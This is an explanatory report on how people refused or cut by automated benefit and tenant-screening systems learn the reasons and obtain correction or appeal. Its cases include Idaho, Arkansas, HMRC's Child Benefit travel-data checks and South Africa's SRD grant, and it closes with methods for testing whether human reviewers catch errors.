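
In August 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual's information from participants throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic," the ACLU of Idaho reports. She left open other solutions. According to the Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), the parties could agree to provide independent assessors who had the manual and could testify for participants, or the state could find a tool without a secret manual. According to the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the state still had no new tool in place by March 2025, nearly three years after a court-ordered deadline.

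### Should a notice mention the software?

In Arkansas, nurses decided how much home care disabled people needed until the state replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm. Paid care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition hadn't changed. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues) describes two lawsuits over the change. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court required notices to be "as specific as reasonably practicable" and to refer to the relevant assessment answers and the algorithm. The state didn't have to explain the algorithm exhaustively.

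In Ledgerwood's own case, Arkansas failed to tell the public about the new method when it proposed the rule that introduced the algorithm, so people who depended on home care had no reason to comment. State courts blocked the rule for this reason. Arkansas issued an emergency rule four days later, and a court blocked that as well.

Courts disagree about whether each notice has to mention the software. As Brown and colleagues explain, the Idaho court required notices to give reasons for a cut but not to mention the budget tool, and a West Virginia court agreed. Arkansas's approach is better for the affected person. If a notice attributes the cut only to her assessment answers, she will look for a mistake in her own file and may miss a change in the formula that affects thousands of people. Idaho's participants noticed the pattern partly because so many of them called the same lawyer.

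### What a refused tenant learns

Private tenants in the United States have no due process rights against a landlord, so Gary Tolliver depends mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a landlord refuses him even partly because of a screening report, the landlord must give him an adverse action notice. It has to include:

- the screening company's name, address and telephone number
- a statement that the company didn't make the decision and can't explain it
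- his right to a free copy of the report if he asks within 60 days
- his right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it

The landlord must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. This requirement may not cover a tenant score like Gary's 540, because the Act defines a credit score by its use in lending.

The notice doesn't have to identify the record that led to the refusal, the landlord's cutoff or anything that would change the result. Gary has to request the report, wait for it and guess which item mattered. The company can't tell him why the landlord refused him, and the Act doesn't require the landlord to do so. Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but courts have mostly not applied it to ordinary leases.

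This may be just enough for Gary, because the free copy should show the other man's eviction case, which he can then dispute. It would help far less in a case like Mary Louis's, where the complaint was about how the score weighted her credit history and left out her voucher. The Act doesn't require a screening company to include risk scores in the copy it sends a consumer. She could confirm that every record was correct and still not know why she scored 324.

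Colorado's disclosure, due within 30 days of a refusal, would at least describe the score's role. A landlord could include the useful details in the first notice without waiting for a law to require them. Gary could respond the same day to a notice that said, "We refused your application because the report lists a 2022 eviction case. If this isn't you, send us proof of your date of birth."

### Explaining the logic in Europe

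In the EU, someone in Gary's position can demand an explanation from the company that calculated the score if the score counts as a solely automated decision. The CJEU's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) defined what that person must receive. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment in detail, partly by invoking trade secrets.

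The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. It might be enough to show her how much the result would have changed with different data. An adequate answer might be "Your two recent changes of address lowered your score by 60 points, and without them you would have passed." Idaho's first redrafted notice would probably have failed this test, because it attached the calculation without explaining the change.

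The CJEU also rejected Austria's general rule that people can't have information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the affected person may see. This resembles the compromise in Idaho, where participants could use the scoring pages but had to respect the publisher's copyright. In both cases, an independent body can check whether the secret is worth protecting. But this process takes time, and few people will go through it over a phone contract.

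The ruling doesn't help if a human played a real part in the decision, as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed in 2026. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that an official made based on the system's output, so a benefits agency can't avoid the duty by adding a reviewer.

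The affected person has to ask for an explanation, and EU or national law can restrict the right to one. Like the Act's oversight duties, the right covers only high-risk AI systems, and few people are likely to benefit from it before those duties start in December 2027.

### The BOSCO source code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program it uses to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a nonprofit that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code after hearing from people who believed that BOSCO had wrongly refused them. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed, citing intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court accepted that these interests deserved protection but did not think they justified withholding code that applied the law to people's rights.

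The CJEU ruled that a formula isn't an adequate explanation for the affected person, and Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the public may see the code. These rulings complement each other. Most people who were refused the discount couldn't read the code, but a programmer at Civio could find a faulty rule and show that it affected everyone in the same circumstances. In Joan's state, a programmer could find the line that adds up paydays without accounting for how often the employer pays. Joan would still need a notice with her own figures to learn that the fault had affected her.

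Source code is most useful for fixed-rule programs like BOSCO. A learned model's output depends largely on weights set using past cases, so researchers would also need the model itself and some way to test it.

### Checking explanations against the law

Even a notice that gives a clear reason may misstate the law. In a University of Maryland master's thesis, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny (2025) tested whether software could detect such errors in notices from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

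The system first turns the state's eligibility manual into a list of legal concepts and logical rules. A language model then breaks the reason in a notice into separate claims, such as "income is over the limit," and translates each one into the same logical form. Finally, a program called a solver checks whether the claims, the facts of the household and the relevant rules can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies the rule that conflicts.

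Sunny tried this on 43 published appeals about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver reached the judge's conclusion in 42. The solver was less reliable at naming the rule that the notice had broken, which a claimant also needs for an appeal. On a 0-to-1 scale that counts both missed rules and wrongly named ones, it scored 0.51 for income cases and 0.83 for citizenship cases.

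The translation into logic also depended heavily on the instructions. Given a strict template, the best of four language models produced a correct rule in 85 of 90 attempts, but with minimal instructions no model managed more than seven. Some of the model answers are also too simple. One makes any household eligible if a member is disabled or at least 60, whereas the real program only relaxes some of its financial tests for these households. In one worked example, the household's income is above the threshold and the notice cites excess income, yet the solver marks the explanation as legally insufficient, even though the thesis elsewhere treats an explanation that matches the facts in this way as valid.

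An agency can lose an appeal because it got the facts wrong, so a claimant's victory is doubtful evidence that the agency's reasoning contradicted the law, though Sunny treats it as such. The thesis's appendix includes an example. In April 2019 Los Angeles County ended a woman's benefits because she had supposedly not completed a periodic report. She appealed in December, well after the 90-day deadline. The county asked for a dismissal, but a judge refused because the notice had been too vague and cited no law. The county then looked at the file again and conceded that she had sent everything on time, so the reason in the notice was false, though it would have been lawful if true.

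The solver would have the same difficulty with Joan's case. If her file records a monthly income of $2,460, the explanation "income over limit" is consistent with the law, and the solver will approve it. Sunny also acknowledges that the stated reason may not be the one that produced the decision. The method could still help an agency catch notices that cite the wrong rule before it mails them. It can't replace showing the claimant the facts on file, because she is often the only person who knows they are wrong.

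### Does disclosure help people cheat?

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions keeps some of the criteria for its Universal Credit reviews confidential because it says disclosing them could help people evade its checks. The concern is reasonable for some criteria. If the department announced that it reviewed every claim with a rent increase of more than £100, a dishonest claimant would report an increase of £99.

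Many other criteria are beyond the claimant's control. In *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024), The Guardian reported that an internal assessment of one of the department's models had found uneven results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Claimants can't change their age to avoid a review. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that disclosure enables harmful gaming only in limited circumstances, mainly where people can easily change what the system measures without changing what it is meant to detect.

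Whether secrecy is justified therefore depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Can the claimant change it? | Likely effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, nationality or disability | Not in practice | Exposes possible discrimination |
| Income or rent that she reports | Only by lying | Small, if staff check documents |
| The exact amount that triggers a review | She can stay just below it | Helps dishonest claimants |
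| The time of day she applies | Yes, at no cost | Makes the criterion useless |

There is a good objection to the first row. A claimant can't change his age, but if he learns that the department rarely checks people like him, he may decide that cheating is safe. Organized criminals could also choose stolen identities that fit a low-risk profile. The department can reduce this danger by reviewing some claims at random, say 2 percent of all claims regardless of score, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a review. Secrecy also does harm, because it prevents claimants from showing that the department selects people by nationality, which may be unlawful however well nationality predicts errors.

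The case for secrecy is much weaker once an agency refuses or cuts a benefit. Joan's second notice reveals her own pay, how the software added it up, and an income limit that the state already publishes. None of this would help a dishonest applicant fake a pay stub. An agency investigating suspected fraud may need to hide a threshold until it finishes checking, but if it then demands money, the claimant needs the facts behind the demand. If an agency still wants to withhold a criterion, it should have to explain to a court or regulator how someone could exploit it.

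## Correction, reconsideration and appeal

Joan Pruitt learns from her second notice that the state treated a month with three paydays as a normal one. To get the decision changed, she can ask the agency to correct its data, ask it to decide again, or appeal to someone independent. Gary Tolliver can also request a data correction, but getting a new decision depends on his landlord, and he has almost no way to appeal to someone independent.

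The main procedures differ in who decides, and in what the person lives on, or where she lives, while she waits:

| Procedure | Who decides | On what evidence | Time allowed for an answer | Payment or home in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting data under the GDPR | The organization that holds the data | What the person sends and what the organization can check | One month, or three in complex cases | No automatic protection |
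| Disputing a US screening report | The screening company | What the applicant sends and what the source of the record confirms | 30 days, sometimes 45 | The landlord can rent to someone else |
| Human intervention under GDPR Article 22(3) | The organization that made the decision | No fixed list, but the person can give her view | One month, or three in complex cases | No automatic protection |
| UK mandatory reconsideration | The department that made the decision | The file and anything new the claimant sends | No legal limit | Usually no payment of the disputed benefit |
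| SNAP fair hearing | A state official who had no part in the decision | What both sides present | 60 days | Benefits continue if she asks in time and her approved period hasn't ended |
| US public housing hearing | An impartial person whom the housing authority selects | What both sides present, after the tenant has seen the authority's documents | Each authority sets its own | The tenancy continues |

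### Correcting the data

The right to correction covers only the facts on file. Under the GDPR, anyone can require an organization to correct inaccurate data about them. They can also ask it to stop using the disputed data while it checks, though it may continue for reasons of important public interest, which a benefits agency would probably claim. Once the organization has corrected the data, it must normally inform everyone it disclosed the data to. A similar duty would help Gary, because several companies may hold the other man's eviction case under his name.

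Correcting the data does little when the rule itself is wrong. Joan's file, for example, contains no false pay stub to remove. Correction also doesn't reopen the decision. After the screening company deletes the eviction case, Gary still needs the landlord to score him again, and outside Colorado the landlord can usually decline.

### Asking the same organization to decide again

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the subject of a solely automated decision the right to obtain human intervention from the organization, to express her point of view, and to contest the decision. The article grants these rights directly when the organization relies on a contract or consent. Benefits agencies usually rely on a law instead, and that law must contain its own safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that these safeguards must include at least the same three rights.

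Each right in Article 22(3) would be weak without the others. A reviewer who never hears from the claimant sees only the information the software used, and a claimant who can give her view but can't contest the decision has no right to a new decision. But the provision sets no standard for the evidence a reviewer must examine and doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the people who run the system. It also leaves the decision in force during the review.

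The UK's Article 22C adds a duty to give the person information about the decision. It covers all significant, solely automated decisions, including those that a law authorizes.

A claimant can't rely on either article if an official was meaningfully involved in refusing her claim. She has to challenge the refusal under the benefit's ordinary rules. In the UK, she must usually ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" within a month, and she can't appeal to an independent tribunal until the department has answered. The department has no legal deadline for answering, so a slow reconsideration also delays the appeal.

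American SNAP offices may offer an informal conference, which doesn't replace the right to a hearing. The Department of Agriculture wrote its framework for state agencies, USDA (2024), in response to an executive order that directed it to identify when applicants could take a decision to a human reviewer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The framework applied only to AI, though it encouraged states to follow it for software that carries out fixed rules, like the program that added up Joan's pay.

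Reconsideration is the fastest remedy for a simple mistake. Dana Ortiz, the official named in Joan's notice, could reread the pay stubs and restore the benefit the same afternoon. But she works in the office that refused Joan, under the same manager and error-rate target.

New Zealand's internal review panels consist of two ministry employees who had no part in the decision and one member of the community. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's internal appeals process* (2025), these panels resolved 1,716 reviews in the year to June 2025. They overturned 9 percent of the decisions and partly changed another 7 percent. Before Idaho abolished reconsiderations of disability budgets, 62 percent of them led to a higher budget. Idaho's reviewers were checking the output of a very faulty tool, so the higher rate doesn't show that they were better at reviewing.

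### Child Benefit stopped on travel data

In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of parents and reviewed their cases afterwards. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and parents who move abroad generally lose it. To find such parents, the Home Office compared HMRC's records with airline passenger data. The data could show a departure by someone who had canceled her trip, and they missed the return of people who flew out but came home another way. One father told The Detail that his family had flown from London to France and returned by ferry (*HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

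HMRC knew that travel data alone couldn't establish where someone lived. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK. This check removed 12 percent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned to use for the first full rollout, in August 2025. It hired temporary workers, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of the one year HMRC had planned, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

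HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and wrote to the parents asking for proof that they lived in the UK. Those who had traveled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. UK claimants generally can't appeal to a tribunal against a suspension, only against the decision that follows it, so these parents first had to try to satisfy HMRC.

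HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused at the end of October. Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks* records that HMRC said at the time it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly." That statement is inconsistent with its later figures. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that about 23,700 cases had closed. About 14,400 of the parents were eligible and 9,300, or 39 percent, were not. In Northern Ireland, where a parent who flew out and came home across the Irish border could appear never to have returned, 744 of 826 parents were eligible.

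Even the 9,300 may include some parents who live in the UK, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that 5,600 enquiries were still open and that HMRC was treating the parents involved as having left the country because they hadn't answered its letters or calls. The number classed as ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February.

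However, a few of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. After the complaints began, HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which it thinks explains why it found a smaller share of them ineligible than in the pilot.

Few of the corrections came through formal reconsideration. By the end of April 2026 there had been only about 300 mandatory reconsiderations, while HMRC had already confirmed about 14,100 parents as eligible. Most of these parents got their money back because HMRC changed its procedure. It brought back a simpler payroll check, restored some payments automatically and accepted answers by phone, all of which it could have done before suspending anyone.

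At 2026–27 rates, a parent with two children loses £44.95 for each week that Child Benefit is suspended. HMRC backdated the payments but couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long it had taken, on average, to restore them. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

HMRC restarted the program in March 2026. It now does the payroll check first and gives parents a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payment. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases. Almost half of those parents were ineligible, so the travel data were evidently useful for choosing whom to ask. The rest were eligible, which is a good reason to keep paying parents until they have had time to answer.

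### The duty to verify a data match

American law has required a similar sequence since 1988. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit because of a data match until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and how to contest it, then wait for the response period to end, which is 30 days unless the benefit program sets its own.

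The agency has to investigate the specific facts behind the adverse decision. Where they are relevant, it must confirm:

- the amount of the income or asset
- whether the person actually had access to it for her own use
- when she had it

The last of these requirements would have ruled out Robodebt's averages, because officials would have had to find out in which weeks the person earned the money. HMRC's first rollout would also have broken the Act's rules if they had applied in the UK, because it suspended payments without verifying the match and sent its letter when the money stopped.

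The Act mainly covers matches that use federal records, so it may not apply when a state compares SNAP files with its own wage database or a private company's data, although SNAP's own rules require states to verify some of these matches. Where the Act does apply, a federal agency's data integrity board can waive verification for certain information about benefit payments if it has high confidence in the data.

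The Act's verification requirement is hard to apply to a risk score. An official can check whether Joan earned $2,460 in May, but a score of 85 doesn't contain a fact to confirm. The official would have to verify any facts the agency relies on to cut the benefit, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the score was a good reason to investigate Joan.

### When a hearing must come first

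The US Constitution's guarantee of due process can require a hearing before an agency stops paying a public benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure that let officials end payments after considering, at most, a written protest, with a full hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before ending payments. Someone who depends on welfare and loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits, and having to look for food and shelter leaves her less able to fight the decision.

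The Court also set out what this hearing must include. The recipient must have timely notice of the reasons and a chance to speak in person, present evidence, and question the witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state doesn't have to provide one. An impartial official then bases the decision on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explains which evidence she relied on. An official who wrote only "the system rated this case high risk" would probably not meet that standard, because the claimant can't question a rating without knowing the facts behind it.

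Six years later the Court declined to require an earlier hearing for another benefit. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments after officials considered his answers to a questionnaire and his medical reports. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed the three factors that Judge Winmill later applied in Idaho:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
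- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop Eldridge's disability payments before giving him a hearing. Unlike welfare, disability benefits weren't based on financial need. The Court also considered medical reports more reliable than the evidence in many welfare cases, which could depend on whether a witness was telling the truth. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

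The test applies differently to an automated cut depending on which safeguard the claimant asks for. Suppose a state's software recommends ending SNAP for 1,000 households partway through their approved periods and is wrong about 200 of them, so the risk of a mistake is one in five. The private interest is close to the one in *Goldberg*, since SNAP pays for food and only low-income households qualify.

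If workers spent five minutes on the pay stubs in each case, the state would need about 83 hours of their time, which would cost about $3,300 at $40 an hour. If they caught 160 of the 200 mistakes, the state would spend about $21 for each one caught. Under the third factor, the state would have almost no excuse for skipping this check.

A full hearing in every case is harder to justify. At three hours each, 1,000 hearings would take 3,000 hours, and the state would go on paying 800 households that no longer qualify. SNAP's rules avoid most of this by requiring hearings only on request. A household that asks within the notice period, usually ten days, keeps its benefits until the decision, but the state can reclaim them if the household loses.

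Joan would not get that protection, because the state refused her at renewal. SNAP benefits don't continue past the end of the approved period, even during an appeal. She has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and the state then has 60 days to hold it and decide, so she could go two months without help even if the state met its deadline.

The Court in *Mathews* was concerned with the risk of error in typical cases, not rare exceptions. This focus can help people who challenge a faulty software rule, because a sample of files can show how many households the rule has harmed.

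### The South African grant appeals

An independent tribunal can't correct much if it sees only the data behind the original refusal. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to adults with very little income. The first decision is fully automated, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*. Software looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks whether more than 624 rand entered her bank account that month.

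Both checks produced serious errors. In 2020 the agency that runs the grant refused 2.1 million people because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database. It later said up to 85 percent of those refusals may have been wrong, as allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* recounts. The bank check didn't distinguish wages from other deposits. The legal scholar Gaffley points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money the applicant received for someone else. An American agency verifying a match would have to ask whether the money was for the applicant's own use.

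A refused applicant could appeal online within 90 days to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. But the rules allowed her to submit only evidence she had provided with her application, and the application form had no space for extra evidence.

Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her 700 rand to buy their mother's medicine. A check of her bank account counts the money as income, and the agency refuses her claim. Her brother could explain the payment in a one-sentence note, but the tribunal can't accept it. The tribunal checks the bank data again, which still shows the 700 rand.

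In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government on most points. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so an occasional gift wouldn't count. He declared the online-only application and the regulations on database and bank checks unconstitutional. He also struck down the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.

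The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a full rehearing with new evidence, which it argued could resolve mistakes in the checks. Twala didn't think this was enough, because applicants would still wait a very long time between applying and getting the result of their appeal. He called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the state's own databases up to date, and concluded that the government kept using the checks partly to reduce the number of people it had to pay.

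Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, and reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development says it can't finalize a planned basic income policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

At the hearing the government relied heavily on the size of the system. Its lawyer said there were about 15 million people on it and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis," according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He accepted that outdated data could exclude people wrongly, but said they could appeal and have the data corrected. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the lawyer's explanation that an applicant can update the relevant database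 herself, after which the tribunal uses the databases to verify her case. That could help someone whose old job is still on record, but not the woman with the medicine money, because the bank's record is accurate.

The volume of cases is a stronger argument against reviewing every application than against reviewing disputed ones, but even the number of appeals is overwhelming. The lawyer for the two organizations that brought the case said that people file a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99 percent. The department's figures, reported in the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* (2024), are similar, with around 10 million appeals, of which roughly 2 percent succeeded. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would take about 167,000 hours, or the full reviewing time of nearly 1,400 people like those in the hypothetical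 benefits office. The tribunal was already far behind in 2022. It had decided 516,442 of the 3.6 million appeals received since late June, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly.

Even with a refusal rate of 99 percent, the tribunal may be right in most cases, because appealing online takes little effort for anyone with a phone and many appellants may not qualify. But if only one in ten appellants had a good case, the tribunal would be wrongly refusing at least nine out of ten of the appellants with good cases.

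### Tenants with a hearing and applicants without one

A tenant in American public housing has much stronger protection than someone applying to a private landlord. If the housing authority wants to end her lease, she can usually ask for a hearing before an impartial person who didn't make or approve the decision and isn't a subordinate of whoever did. She can examine the relevant documents beforehand, and the authority may not rely on any it refused to show her. The tenancy continues until the process is over, and the authority then normally needs a court order to evict her. In some cases involving crime, the authority can skip its own hearing if the state's courts offer an adequate one.

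Voucher holders have similar rights against the housing authority, which generally must offer a hearing before it stops paying their landlord. Applicants who are refused a voucher or a public apartment get a less formal review. None of these procedures covers a private landlord's choice of tenants, so Mary Louis's voucher didn't entitle her to a hearing about SafeRent's score.

Gary has to dispute the report with the screening company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The company must investigate for free, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything inaccurate or that it can't verify. If he sends more relevant information during that time, the company can take up to 15 days longer, so he should include proof of his date of birth in his first letter.

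If Gary receives the report a week after the refusal and disputes the eviction case that day, the company's answer may come more than five weeks after the refusal, by which time somebody else will probably have signed the lease. He can have the company send the corrected report to the landlord, but federal law doesn't require the landlord to reconsider his application. The correction may help him with his next application, unless the next landlord buys its reports from another company that has made the same mistake.

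A shorter deadline would help, but some records take time to investigate. The landlord could help more by holding the apartment for two days when an applicant says a record isn't his. At a rent of $1,500 a month, this would cost about $100 if the apartment stood empty. Two days would often be enough to compare dates of birth, though not to settle a dispute over unpaid rent.

### How few mistakes appeals correct

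In a hypothetical case, an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10 percent of them appeal and half of those succeed, appeals correct 50 refusals and leave 950 in place. Even a tribunal that decided every appeal correctly would correct only 100, because the other 900 people did not appeal.

Real figures rarely measure the same thing, because agencies don't know how many of their refusals are wrong. In South Africa, the appeal court heard that about 15 million people were on the grant system and the state was paying about 8.5 million, which left roughly 6.5 million without the grant. A million appeals a month would be about 15 percent of that group. If 1 percent of those appeals succeeded, they would reverse 10,000 refusals, or about one in 650. In the UK, the 300 or so mandatory reconsiderations equal about 3 percent of the number of parents HMRC found ineligible for Child Benefit.

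The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how to calculate the reversal rate. Claimants who appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration won 58.6 percent of the time, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 percent. An agency can cite the lower figure to defend its decisions and its critics can cite the higher one to attack them, but neither is the error rate, because nobody independent had examined the decisions that people didn't appeal.

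Some people don't appeal because they miss the deadline or can't manage the procedure, and others because they expect to lose. John Mokoele, the South African department's director of appeals, said that most appellants now realize that appealing "may not yield positive results," and attributed this to the department's checks. If people with good cases draw the same conclusion, a low success rate will reduce the number of mistakes that reach a tribunal.

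An agency can also lose appeals without changing its system. During Robodebt, an Australian tribunal ruled from 2017 onwards against debts calculated by averaging income. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and binding, and it kept using averages until late 2019. The people who appealed no longer had to pay, but others in the same position went on paying.

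Successful appeals can do much more good if the agency looks for their cause. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals came from the rule that misread Joan's paydays. If these cases are as likely to reach the tribunal as the rest, they will account for about 30 of the 50 successful appeals. The agency could then correct the rule and search its files for other households with three paydays in the month it counted. It would find the remaining 570 or so without waiting for them to appeal.

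## Testing whether review corrects errors

An agency learns from appeals only about the claimants who come forward. It has to test its reviewers to find out what they miss in the other files. Auditors, courts and journalists usually have less information, often only the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow.

### Two reviewers who both override 10 percent

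Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and 100 of these recommendations are wrong. One reviewer, Ruth, overrides exactly those 100. Another, Martin, overrides 100 recommendations at random without reading the files. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 10 of his overrides will correct an error and about 90 will introduce one. Both reviewers have an override rate of 10 percent, so they would look equally independent of the software in the agency's statistics.

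Two measures distinguish overrides that correct errors from overrides that introduce them. A reviewer's correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations she overturns, and her false override rate is the share of right recommendations she overturns.

| | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Correction rate | 100 of 100 (100%) | about 10 of 100 (10%) |
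| False override rate | 0 of 900 (0%) | about 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | about 180 |

Without a reviewer, the agency would get 100 claims wrong. Martin's review raises that to about 180, because he upholds 90 wrong refusals and approves 90 people who don't qualify.

Martin's correction rate and false override rate are equal, and they would still be equal if he overrode half the files at random. Equal rates mean a reviewer isn't distinguishing wrong recommendations from right ones, however often he overrides. An outsider should therefore ask for both rates and compare them.

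*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates how well someone recognizes a problem from how readily they report one. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious of the software will overturn more recommendations, both wrong and right. With better evidence, such as pay stubs, she can overturn more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones.

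Frequent overrides can make decisions less accurate, as an experiment with used cars shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. They therefore rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice (the correction rate) and about 28 percent of the correct advice (the false override rate). With these overrides, they were right at most about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had accepted all the advice.

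Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although it was no more accurate in those cases. The display changed how often people overrode the advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. A benefits agency's override rate could likewise fall after a screen redesign without its reviewers getting any better or worse at judging the advice.

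Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured these objectively, and excluded those that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. They found 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. Little evidence therefore exists on how often experienced caseworkers make either error, so an agency will have to measure the rates among its own staff.

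### Seeded errors

Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. The most direct way to know is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a tester places in a reviewer's caseload to see whether she catches them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls this mystery shopping in its consultation draft and suggests that organizations do it repeatedly.

For example, a tester could copy Joan Pruitt's case, with its three paydays in one month and its recommendation to refuse. A reviewer who accepts the refusal has missed the error. The tester already knows the right answer, so nobody has to argue afterwards about who was correct. She can also include rare mistakes that would do serious harm. At 45 minutes a file, reviewing 60 files with seeded errors would take only 45 hours, less than 4 percent of the 1,200 hours a month that the hypothetical office with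 10 reviewers has.

A tester will only seed files with mistakes she has thought of. The people who designed Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system probably wouldn't have seeded a file with averaged wages, because they believed averaging was correct.

It is also difficult to make test files realistic. Reviewers may learn to recognize them by their thin histories. A conscientious reviewer will also want to phone the employer named in the file, so somebody has to be ready to answer as that employer. An agency could alter real files instead, but it would then have to stop every resulting letter from reaching the claimant.

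The test files should include some correct recommendations that look odd at first, such as one based on a high income that turns out to be genuine. Without them, a reviewer who overrode every file would get a perfect score.

### What 60 tests can show

If the office's reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, they may still miss some errors of this kind in other cases. A team that missed 5 percent of such errors would have about a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60 (0.95 to the 60th power), so the result only just rules out a miss rate of 5 percent.

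If reviewers catch all *n* seeded errors, the highest plausible miss rate *p* at 95 percent confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Seeded errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be | Reviewers' time at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 45 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 225 hours |

Reviewers who catch all 60 errors in a test could still miss 5 percent of errors in practice. If the office gets 2,000 wrong flags a month, that rate would mean wrongly refusing 100 claimants every month. If the reviewers missed six of the 60 errors, the best estimate of their miss rate would be 10 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percent.

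The same 60 tests provide much less information about each reviewer. If 10 people share them equally, each gets six, and someone who caught all six errors could still be missing 39 percent of errors overall. The office can therefore use the test to judge its procedure, but not to rank its staff. To check whether reviewers miss more errors in immigrants' files, it would need enough seeded errors in each group. Even if reviewers caught all 30 out of 30 in each group, they could still be missing almost 10 percent in either.

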